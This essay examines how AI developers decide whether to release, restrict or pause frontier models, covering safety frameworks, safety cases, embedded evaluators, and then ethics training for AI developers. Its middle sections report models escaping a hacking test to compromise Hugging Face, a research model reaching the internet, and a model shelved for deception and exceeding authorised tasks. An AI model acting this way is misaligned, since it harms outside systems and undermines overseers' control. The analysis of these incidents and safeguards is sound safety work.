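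OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model that has reached "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that has reached "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The more concrete a limit is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk that worries people, according to one of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). For example, a company can measure a test score exactly, but a model might pass the test and still be dangerous. Another researcher said that limits set too early hold back useful work, while limits set too late are useless when people need them.

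Anthropic now relies less on fixed rules for each level and more on what it calls a strong argument that a model is safe. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the policy harder to enforce because, as Anthropic acknowledges, organisations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

### Benefits, rivals and the final say

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish Risk Reports, which explain whether the company believes the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks of training or deploying them. The rule in OpenAI's framework mentions only risk, but somebody has to decide when a risk is "sufficiently" small, and the value of the product probably sometimes affects that judgement.

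Suppose a new model would give its users $500 million a month in benefits beyond what existing models offer, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. A two-month delay would cost users $1 billion in benefits, so it is worthwhile if the extra safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in a risk like this, which is probably one reason companies use capability thresholds instead. Still, a company that argues a quick release has large benefits should count only the improvement over existing models, and only for the length of the delay.

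Companies also consider their rivals. Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that its main rivals are doing the same.

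The argument has some force, but every company can make it at once. If three companies each release a risky model because the other two have similar ones, each can truthfully say that it added little, but the public faces the risk from all three. The change also disappointed people who had taken the old policy as a promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled that almost every Anthropic employee they had asked described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

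OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it announces the change and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind similarly said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

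The final decision mostly rests with company leaders. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a corporate governance body to approve the safety argument before general release. Anthropic adds a check when it relies on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February version, the risk report then needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be financially independent of the company. The extra check is well placed because pointing to rivals' risks is the easiest excuse to abuse.

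These rules keep changing. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to help them secure their software.

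"Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This supports the restriction, because the clearest improvement was in the ability more useful to attackers. An attacker needs a flaw that can be exploited, while a defender mainly needs to know that the flaw exists, although defenders can also use the ability to exploit flaws to work out which ones to repair first.

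The restriction kept the model from most people for about two months, and Anthropic lost whatever they would have paid for it. Those with systems to defend, such as a small software firm or a hospital outside the programme, had to rely on weaker tools or on the larger companies whose products they used. In return, criminals did not get the model while the selected organisations were looking for flaws. How many attacks this prevented is unknown.

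On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use ("Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5," June 2026). It came with the filters that caused many false alarms in biology. General users got most of the benefit two months late, and Anthropic accepted the risk that someone would get a harmful request past the filters.

A head start helps defenders most when they can act quickly. Software companies can sometimes repair a flaw within days, so two months may be enough to fix many of the most dangerous flaws. Vaccines and hospital preparations take much longer, so a similar head start would help less against a biological weapon. To guard against biological weapons, an AI developer would have to rely more on filters and on checking who its users are.

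In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, CNN reported (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause delays any benefits the public might get from those models in medicine or science.

Anthropic has continued to develop models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He wants the industry to slow down instead, and says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The decisions on Mythos Preview make this claim plausible, but Amodei has an obvious interest in making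 it.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, and then shelved its successor. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, describes Astra as the company's first model to reach that threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards.

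OpenAI makes the main argument for releasing such a model in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI believes that AI can give defenders an advantage for a brief period, before strong hacking abilities become widely available. If so, withholding the model from defenders also does harm, and the harm grows as attackers catch up. But this is a better argument for giving the model to defenders, as Anthropic did in April, than for giving it to everyone. General release makes sense only if the safeguards stop most attackers, or if a selective programme would leave out too many defenders.

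The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026). These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

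Releasing a model that can break into well-protected systems and then holding back one that sometimes exceeds its instructions can make sense, because the risks differ. The main worry with the first model was that a malicious user might misuse it, and a company can block or monitor such users. The second could cause harm while working for an honest customer who had given it access to files and accounts. Filters that look for suspicious requests would not help much, because the request would be innocent.

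Customers probably lost little. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they missed only the new model's improvements. The wait was also short, since OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "AI #195". OpenAI lost sales and some ground to its competitors, but it avoided giving a less reliable agent to a very large number of people at once.

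Most outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to release it. But Baronchelli said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without knowing that, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's standard was strict or the model was so bad that any company would have held it back.

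Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight. He also warned against simply training a model to do better on the tests it had failed, since the improvement might not carry over to new situations. That warning applies to any model that follows a shelved one, and the important evidence is how the new model behaves on tests its developers did not use during training.

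### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test of hacking ability and compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure the full risk. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Because the harm occurred during testing, deciding not to release the models to the public would not have prevented it.

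OpenAI responded by slowing its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, which adds about $20 to every $100 spent running them.

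The next pause followed an incident on September 20, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company told the Associated Press that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). OpenAI resumed on October 1.

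OpenAI lost up to eleven days of work on its best models through this pause, and perhaps part of its lead. The public lost little directly, since existing products stayed available, though future products may arrive slightly later. The pause avoided the risk that another model would reach outside systems through the same weakness before staff had fixed it. This looks like one of the easier decisions, because the fault was known and the repair was fairly short.

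Pausing is much harder when nobody can fix the risk in two weeks. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A shared pause would reduce that disadvantage. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of coordinating such a pause with rival companies, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Agreement may be hard to reach, however.

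The September incident also shows how a safety case works. A safety case, long used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's safety case for the training run relied on two assumptions. The first, that the model could not reach the live internet, turned out to be false. The second was that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

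The failure exposed a weakness in the argument, but writing the argument down was still useful because staff could see which assumption had failed and which other training runs relied on it. If the company had merely concluded that training was "low risk", staff would have had a harder time knowing what to check.

A safety case can also make a set of safeguards look stronger than it is. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. But if whatever defeats the first also tends to defeat the second, the true figure could be close to one in 100. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence that the safeguards fail independently, as well as evidence of how often each one fails.

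OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, says the company wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run of this type continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. By November the company had made the process more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for the research, internal use and public release stages. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

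Anthropic's risk reports use a similar kind of argument. The section on misaligned models in the August *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low. A list of limitations follows, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This format lets critics dispute a particular claim rather than a general assurance. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch some mistakes, but a model is a poor independent judge of whether people should trust models like it.

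### What insiders say

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

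Some sources thought the problem was fixable, but others doubted it and wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, a worry also found in studies of other technology companies.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. The spokesperson's one example was that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. In the replies Mills reported, neither company denied that employees were worried.

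The article is good evidence of a serious dispute, but not of how many employees share each view. Readers cannot know how the reporter found the sources or whether every source had direct knowledge of the models. Alarmed people also have more reason to contact a journalist. The companies' public statements have the opposite bias. Anonymous press accounts and company statements are weaker evidence than systematic interviews, in which researchers choose participants by a stated method, ask them about the same topics and publish how they analysed the answers.

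Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Most of the others were academics. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether companies would release models that could significantly speed up AI research. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed this, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company or the government.

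The researchers also counted the reasons participants gave:

| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Releasing the model would help competitors | 12 |
| Internal use | The company needs its limited computing power for its own research | 10 |
| Internal use | The abilities could spread to people the company does not trust | 6 |
| Public release | The company needs revenue and investment | 10 |
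| Public release | The government would intervene | 7 |
| Public release | The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| Public release | Outside customers would find valuable uses | 4 |
| Public release | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

The two most common reasons for keeping a model internal were commercial. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling access to the model would waste that computing power. This complicates the debate that Axios described, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping a model to itself for safety or to get ahead, and it may well have both motives.

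These interviews also have weaknesses. Most of the people invited did not take part, and ten of the 25 participants came through referrals and professional contacts. The first author alone identified the themes, and the team sorted participants into the three groups using Claude, a model made by one of the companies under discussion. Field and colleagues also report that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for internal use. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of ten out of 20, although it describes a somewhat broader expectation. Both figures suggest that many of these researchers expected secrecy, but neither is a good estimate for the profession.

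The interviews also took place a year before the events of autumn 2026, and they record predictions, not what happened inside any company. The press and the companies are still the main sources for recent events. It is reasonable to trust them on facts that would be hard to invent, such as a cancelled launch, and to be more sceptical about motives and how widely people share an opinion.

### Release, restraint and internal use

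The most obvious argument for release is that many people benefit. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that AI companies have much less expertise than outsiders in every field except AI, so they gain more by letting others use their models than by trying to do everything themselves. A hospital or a materials laboratory will think of uses that the model's developers would not.

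Releasing a model also helps people learn about it. Users try things that testers did not think of, and their complaints can lead to better safeguards, as they did with Fable 5's biology filter. Independent researchers can study a released model more easily. One interviewee called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor" because the outside world would know less.

But learning from use works only for mistakes that people can survive and correct. A company can fix a chatbot's bad cooking advice the next day, but if someone uses a model to build a weapon, a better filter comes too late. Holding back also lets the company change its mind later, as with the photographs left out of the anti-trafficking tool.

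Restricting a model to selected users is a reasonable compromise when the danger is misuse. Some people still benefit, and the company can watch a small number of users closely. But it also gives the company a lot of power over who benefits, and large organisations with existing contacts are likely to come first. Publishing the selection criteria and reserving places for smaller defenders, such as public hospitals, would help.

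If the danger is that the model misbehaves, keeping it internal may not help much. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before the public could use them. Staff also tend to give internal models more access to valuable systems, including the computers used to train the next model. In its August report, Anthropic judged that the kinds of misbehaviour it had identified were more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through external use. A company that cites such a risk as its reason for withholding a model should apply conditions at least as strict to its own staff.

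Six of the researchers in the study by Field and colleagues worried that keeping the best models for internal use could concentrate power. If those models speed up AI research, their makers could pull further ahead of everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. Voters and legislators who see only the less powerful public models might also underestimate how far the technology has come.

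Existing rules only partly cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. In its October roadmap, Anthropic acknowledges that policies against dangerous releases may also need to address the pace of research, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

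A model should therefore get a serious review before the company considers releasing it, because by then staff may have used it for months. OpenAI's three stages are an improvement for this reason, provided that the review before internal use can stop a model. Critics who want to end all training go further. Their position makes sense if nobody can control the next generation of models even inside a laboratory, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether that is true. Companies that disagree should say what evidence would change their minds. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is a start, but it leaves Anthropic to decide when that point has come.

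### Evaluators inside the companies

One way to check such decisions is to let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

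Such evaluators could answer some questions that the public record leaves open. They could see the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and judge how bad the results were. They could also check whether a company met its own conditions before ending a pause, and whether staff were using a model the company considered too dangerous for customers. An ordinary auditor who receives a finished model just before launch can do little of this.

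There is some reason to expect the assessors to be independent. In September Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried unsuccessfully to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it. Two months later OpenAI named Transluce as one of its assessors, so public criticism did not disqualify it. But Transluce may be less outspoken now that it depends on OpenAI for access.

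The embedded evaluators have less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. The evaluators can publish criticism, but the announced arrangements give them no power to stop a release. The companies also chose them and could presumably end the arrangements. Six people may struggle to follow the work of a company that uses AI to do much of its research. If they rely on the company's own staff and tools to understand that work, they may miss whatever the company has missed.

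Voluntary access is much better than none, and it gives governments a model to copy. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. A law could guarantee them access to the company and funding from elsewhere, and require them to tell a regulator if the company breaks its own release rules. The regulator would then need the power to delay the release, so that it could act on the warning before the model caused harm.

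## The training and support developers ask for

Even an evaluator who works inside a company sees only a few of its developers' decisions. The rest depend largely on whether developers can recognise a risk and find someone to ask about it. Few have had much preparation for this. Only one of the 40 developers Griffin interviewed in 2022 had taken a university course devoted to ethics.

### Thirteen developers of medical AI

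For *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), Fantus, Li and colleagues ran two online focus groups in 2024 with 13 people from five US academic institutions. Seven were graduate students or research assistants, five were research faculty and one was a programmer. Their projects included predicting disease, reading diagnostic images and analysing patient records.

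Most of the developers had picked up AI ethics informally, from journal articles, social media, supervisors and seminars. One had studied ethics at medical school but had never thought about it in machine learning research until journal reviewers raised it. Another followed specialists on X because there was too much research to keep up with. This person also had good mentors and attributed that to luck.

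Feedback from reviewers is a poor substitute for training because it comes after the team has collected the data and built the model. Social media is faster, but what people see there depends on who they follow.

One participant stayed silent while the others discussed how they had learned. When prompted, this person said they had received so little training that they might be making mistakes without realising it: "I don't even know what the problems are". This was the participant whose reviewers had raised ethics, so that feedback had evidently not been enough.

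Another participant said, "I'm not really focused on ethics", and preferred to work on accuracy. A developer with that focus might well fix some ethical problems anyway. A colleague who worked on radiation therapy worried that a model built only on the team's own data would be unfair to Black and Asian patients, and saw this as a data science problem too, because a biased model works badly on new patients. But a developer who cared only about accuracy would have no technical reason to ask whether patients had agreed to this use of their records, since missing consent doesn't make a model less accurate. Fantus and colleagues recommend seminars on telling ethical issues from technical ones, but it may be more useful to teach developers that a problem can be both.

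### What they asked for

The participants suggested several kinds of help, each of which would solve a different problem:

| Request | Problem it would address | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Current guidelines that are easy to find | Developers learn the rules by chance | How to apply a general rule to a particular model |
| A checklist | Developers don't know what to look for | Problems that nobody put on the list |
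| Scenarios for testing a model | A model may be open to abuse or stop working well over time | Failures that the scenarios don't cover |
| Data shared between institutions | Some groups of patients are missing from the data | Whether patients agreed to the sharing |
| AI expertise on ethics review boards | Boards give confusing advice about AI | Harms outside the board's remit |
| A bioethicist on the team | Developers have nobody to ask during the work | Who decides when the bioethicist and the team disagree |
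| More training | Developers can't recognise a problem | Whether they have time to deal with it |

The participant who asked for a checklist didn't know what the problems were, and a checklist suits that situation well. Shared data needs the most care. One participant considered it unethical to use patient data for anything outside the agreed purpose, and each additional institution that holds the records makes such use more likely. Training a shared model while each hospital keeps its own data would avoid some of that risk.

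Two groups of academics cannot show how common these wishes are, and developers at companies might want other things. The facilitator also told participants that she had a background in clinical ethics and bioethics, which may have made them more likely to ask for a bioethicist.

### Knowing enough to use the tools

Developers in industry have similar gaps in their knowledge, and tools don't always fill them. Deng and colleagues describe misuse of interpretability tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, as well as of fairness toolkits. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour.

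For example, a chart might show that a pneumonia model relies heavily on which hospital took the X-ray. A data scientist who might have stayed suspicious without the chart could decide that this makes sense, because some hospitals treat sicker patients. But the model may only have learned to recognise the hospital's scanner, in which case it will fail elsewhere.

Using privacy tools also requires knowledge. Sarathy and colleagues found in 2023 that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy. Someone who doesn't know that a smaller epsilon means more noise cannot sensibly choose a value for epsilon.

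Engineers also often cannot explain the results of a fairness test to a manager, and people trained in law or ethics struggle to turn a policy into instructions an engineer can follow. According to Deng and colleagues, generative AI has made both problems worse. Fair output is hard to define for a system that can write almost anything, and it may be unclear which groups the output affects.

### Learning at work

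For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (2024), Madaio, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had created training in responsible AI. Most of the 40 worked in the technology industry, and 35 were in the United States. The researchers had all worked at a large technology company, and several had run such training.

Most participants had learned about responsible AI at work, largely by looking for material on their own. They searched company websites, took online courses, and read books and research papers. Many worried about the quality of what they found. At one company, people had used "fairness", "human-centered ML" and "responsible AI" for overlapping work, so a newcomer might not know which term to search for.

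The material they found mostly taught calculations and procedures, such as how to compare a model's performance across groups, use a toolkit or pass the company's review. One trainer had learners reproduce a method for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. The trainer feared the learners would conclude that linear algebra could solve gender bias, but suspected that without the exercise they wouldn't care about the subject at all.

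Practitioners also wanted help with conversations. Some didn't know how to correct a colleague's harmful misconception or persuade a manager to pay for a fix, and trainers found these skills hard to teach. Learners and trainers also disagreed about what training is for. Learners often wanted exact instructions for getting through the company's review, while trainers wanted to develop learners' judgement. A developer with a launch next week needs the instructions, but they will be little help with a problem the company has not seen before.

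### What courses achieve

Many trainers preferred small live classes, where people could argue about a case and ask questions. *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* describes workshops of this kind, which its researchers developed with Meta. But employers often wanted something short that could reach everyone, because live workshops take much more staff time. If 1,000 employees take a 45-minute online course, they spend 750 working hours on it. A one-day workshop would take 8,000 hours, and someone would have to teach it 50 times to groups of 20.

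Short courses can fail. One trainer told Madaio and colleagues that employees would say they knew their company had AI principles but could not name any. Trainers also find it hard to test what people have learned. They can check whether a learner has calculated an error rate correctly, but it is harder to check whether the learner would notice a harmful product, so some trainers relied on anecdotes and testimonials.

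Universities have the same difficulty. Most evaluations of ethics teaching in computing use surveys to measure students' satisfaction or awareness, according to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computing students' job searches. After a Harvard pilot that added ethics lectures to ordinary computing courses, 85% of students agreed that the lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues. Horton and colleagues found that taking several ethics modules in one semester did not make students more confident about handling ethical problems. Students' confidence fell between semesters, and further modules only restored it to its original level. This suggests that occasional refreshers may be better than concentrated teaching, though confidence is a poor measure of ability.

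Courses may even encourage the belief that technology alone can solve social problems, as the trainer with the word embeddings feared. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. Those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism held this belief more strongly, though they also scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and readiness to act. The survey cannot show that the courses caused either difference, because people who already thought this way may have been more likely to take one.

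The most important test of this training is whether graduates later build better systems. According to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), the claim that students go on to reason ethically about what they build is untested, at least for theory courses. *We Are AI* (2025), which presents an open course on responsible AI, likewise says that teaching methods in this field still need rigorous evaluation.

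### Mentors and embedded ethicists

A mentor can raise an ethical question when the developer has to make the decision. *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how research mentors do this at each stage of a project. Trainees might examine who is missing from a dataset, or blur faces and remove identifying details from images before storing them. For *The Conduit by which Change Happens* (2025), Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio held workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry. They also found that the main phases of this work are opportunities to learn from colleagues.

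The main drawback of mentoring is that it takes up the mentor's time, which companies may not count as part of the job. Many of the people Madaio and colleagues interviewed had created training as a side project. How well mentoring works also depends heavily on the mentor. One trainer described the difficulty of learning under "a team lead who just shuts everyone down". A friendlier mentor may still pass on blind spots, particularly if people choose mentors who share their values.

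An ethicist on the team would bring a different background. In 2022 McLennan and colleagues proposed "embedded ethics" for medical AI, in which ethicists work with developers to anticipate problems and deal with them as they arise. (Harvard's similarly named programme, Embedded EthiCS, adds ethics lectures to computing courses.) For instance, the ethicist could ask about consent before the hospital transfers any records, while the plan is still easy to change.

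Specialists are expensive, however, and one who divides a working week between ten teams has only half a day for each. Deng and colleagues cite two recent studies in which companies tried and failed to bring subject experts into model testing because schedules did not match and budgets were too small. An embedded ethicist also needs some authority. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often knew what was wrong with a product but could not make the product team change it.

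### Review before funding

Expert review costs less than a permanent ethicist, because a panel can examine many projects. University researchers in the United States already have institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in studies. Several of the medical developers said advice from these boards had left them more confused. Adding someone who understands AI would help with questions about consent and reusing data, but would not widen the board's remit. Under US rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board may therefore approve the use of patient records without asking whether the finished model would disadvantage some patients.

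Stanford University set up a separate panel to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals for AI research:

1. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant application, setting out the main risks to society and how their design will reduce them.
2. The funding programme picks the proposals it wants to support.
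3. Academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology review the statements, and may ask for changes or suggest a collaborator.
4. The panel makes a recommendation, and the programme releases the money once the researchers have completed the process.

In one example, researchers plan an AI system to keep students from dropping out. The system might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep, so the team brings in a specialist on marginalised students and tests whether the system works across groups. The panel raises such problems before the team collects data, and also reaches researchers who would never volunteer for ethics advice.

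The process takes academics' time and can delay a grant. It also covers only the plan, so a team could later change its data or aims without the panel knowing. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but Bernstein and colleagues were evaluating their own panel, and the researchers may have wanted to please a body connected to their funding. Many respondents also wanted more structured help with thinking through the risks.

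A company could borrow the idea by requiring a review before it assigns staff to a proposed project. The review would then happen while the team and its managers still want something from each other.

### Tools for people who aren't interested

Researchers can make a tool more practical by designing it with the people who will use it. Wang and colleagues worked with ten practitioners in 2024 to design Farsight, which helps developers identify possible harms while prototyping a product with a language model. Co-design takes time from busy practitioners, and a tool that closely fits one kind of work may be useless for another. Volunteers may also care more about ethics than most eventual users do.

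*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* describes an organisation whose governance team had produced templates and training modules with step-by-step instructions. Developers largely ignored the assessment templates. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness in a design template, and another team filled in its templates afterwards, just to show clients that it had complied.

The researchers then tried to get such people interested. They recruited 29 practitioners with advertisements about evaluating machine learning, to avoid attracting only ethics enthusiasts. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project, first without help and then, for a different fairness goal, after seeing stories a language model had written about the project. The researchers randomly assigned participants to plain stories or to vivid ones with concrete, severe and surprising harms. In one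 vivid story, a maintenance system neglects a lift because its only user is a disabled employee, who is then trapped inside for hours.

| Stories | Minutes on first task | Minutes on second task | New categories of harm in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Vivid | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

People who saw vivid stories spent about three times as long on the second task as on the first. They also found over four times as many new categories of harm as people who saw plain stories. One participant, who worked on code generation, at first dismissed the whole subject and listed no harms. After reading the stories, this participant accepted that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English.

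Some of the increase may have come from harms mentioned in the stories, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. The vivid stories were also slightly less relevant, and some were too dramatic. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants and nine replied. The six who had seen vivid stories described changes such as stricter checks on data labels, while the three who had seen plain ones reported only vague or future plans, or no change. Nine replies are too few to establish an effect, and people who had changed something may have been more likely to reply.

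### Reminders, advice and better data

A larger experiment measured the systems that developers built. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicted people's mathematical ability from details in a job application. About four fifths were taking part in a university bootcamp and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly gave them one of four starting points:

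- **Biased data:** the people in the training data were not representative.
- **Better data:** the data did not have this problem.
- **Biased data and a reminder:** a non-technical note warned that algorithms can be biased.
- **Biased data, a reminder and advice:** engineers also received a plain-language paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data.

The researchers then ran the algorithms on 20,000 other people whose real test scores they knew. Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with better data worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing random variation in the errors rather than bias.

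Engineers who understood the technical advice reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The researchers did not randomly assign who understood the advice, so those who did may simply have been better engineers. Still, a company that sends developers a technical guide without checking whether they can use it could make their algorithms worse.

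This gives some support to the medical developers' request for shared data, provided that pooling makes the data more representative. Pooling records from ten hospitals that mostly treat white patients would produce a larger dataset with the same gap. The experiment is less relevant to downstream developers, who often can't change the training data of the model they use.

### Requests and evidence

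Developers' requests are good evidence of what they find difficult, but weaker evidence of what would help. The medical developers wanted guidelines and a checklist, yet reading a code of ethics made no detectable difference in the experiment by McNamara and colleagues. A checklist tied to a particular model may do better, but the focus groups did not try one, and the interviews about learning at work did not test any training.

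In experiments, better data led engineers to build less biased algorithms, vivid stories led practitioners to consider more harms, and suggestions from a language model improved privacy assessments in the Privy study. Only the first result was a change in a working system, and it came from an exercise, without customers waiting for the result or a manager who could overrule the engineer.

Requests come mostly from people who already see a need. A developer who thinks responsible AI has nothing to do with their model is unlikely to ask for a mentor or a bioethicist. A company that offers only the support its staff request will probably miss the people who need it most.

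### Whose duty it is

Offering training can let an employer avoid making other changes that developers need. If a company teaches engineers to spot bias but doesn't move the launch date, it gives them a responsibility without the time to meet it. Fantus and colleagues found that growing attention to ethics had put extra obligations on developers who had no training in resolving the problems. Madaio and colleagues favour more mentoring, but they also warn against making workers responsible for changing a company's culture when the company discourages them from raising concerns.

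The survey and interviews by Baldassarre and colleagues support this worry. Teams that left known problems unfixed often had ideas for fixing them but too little time, and a course would not have given them more.

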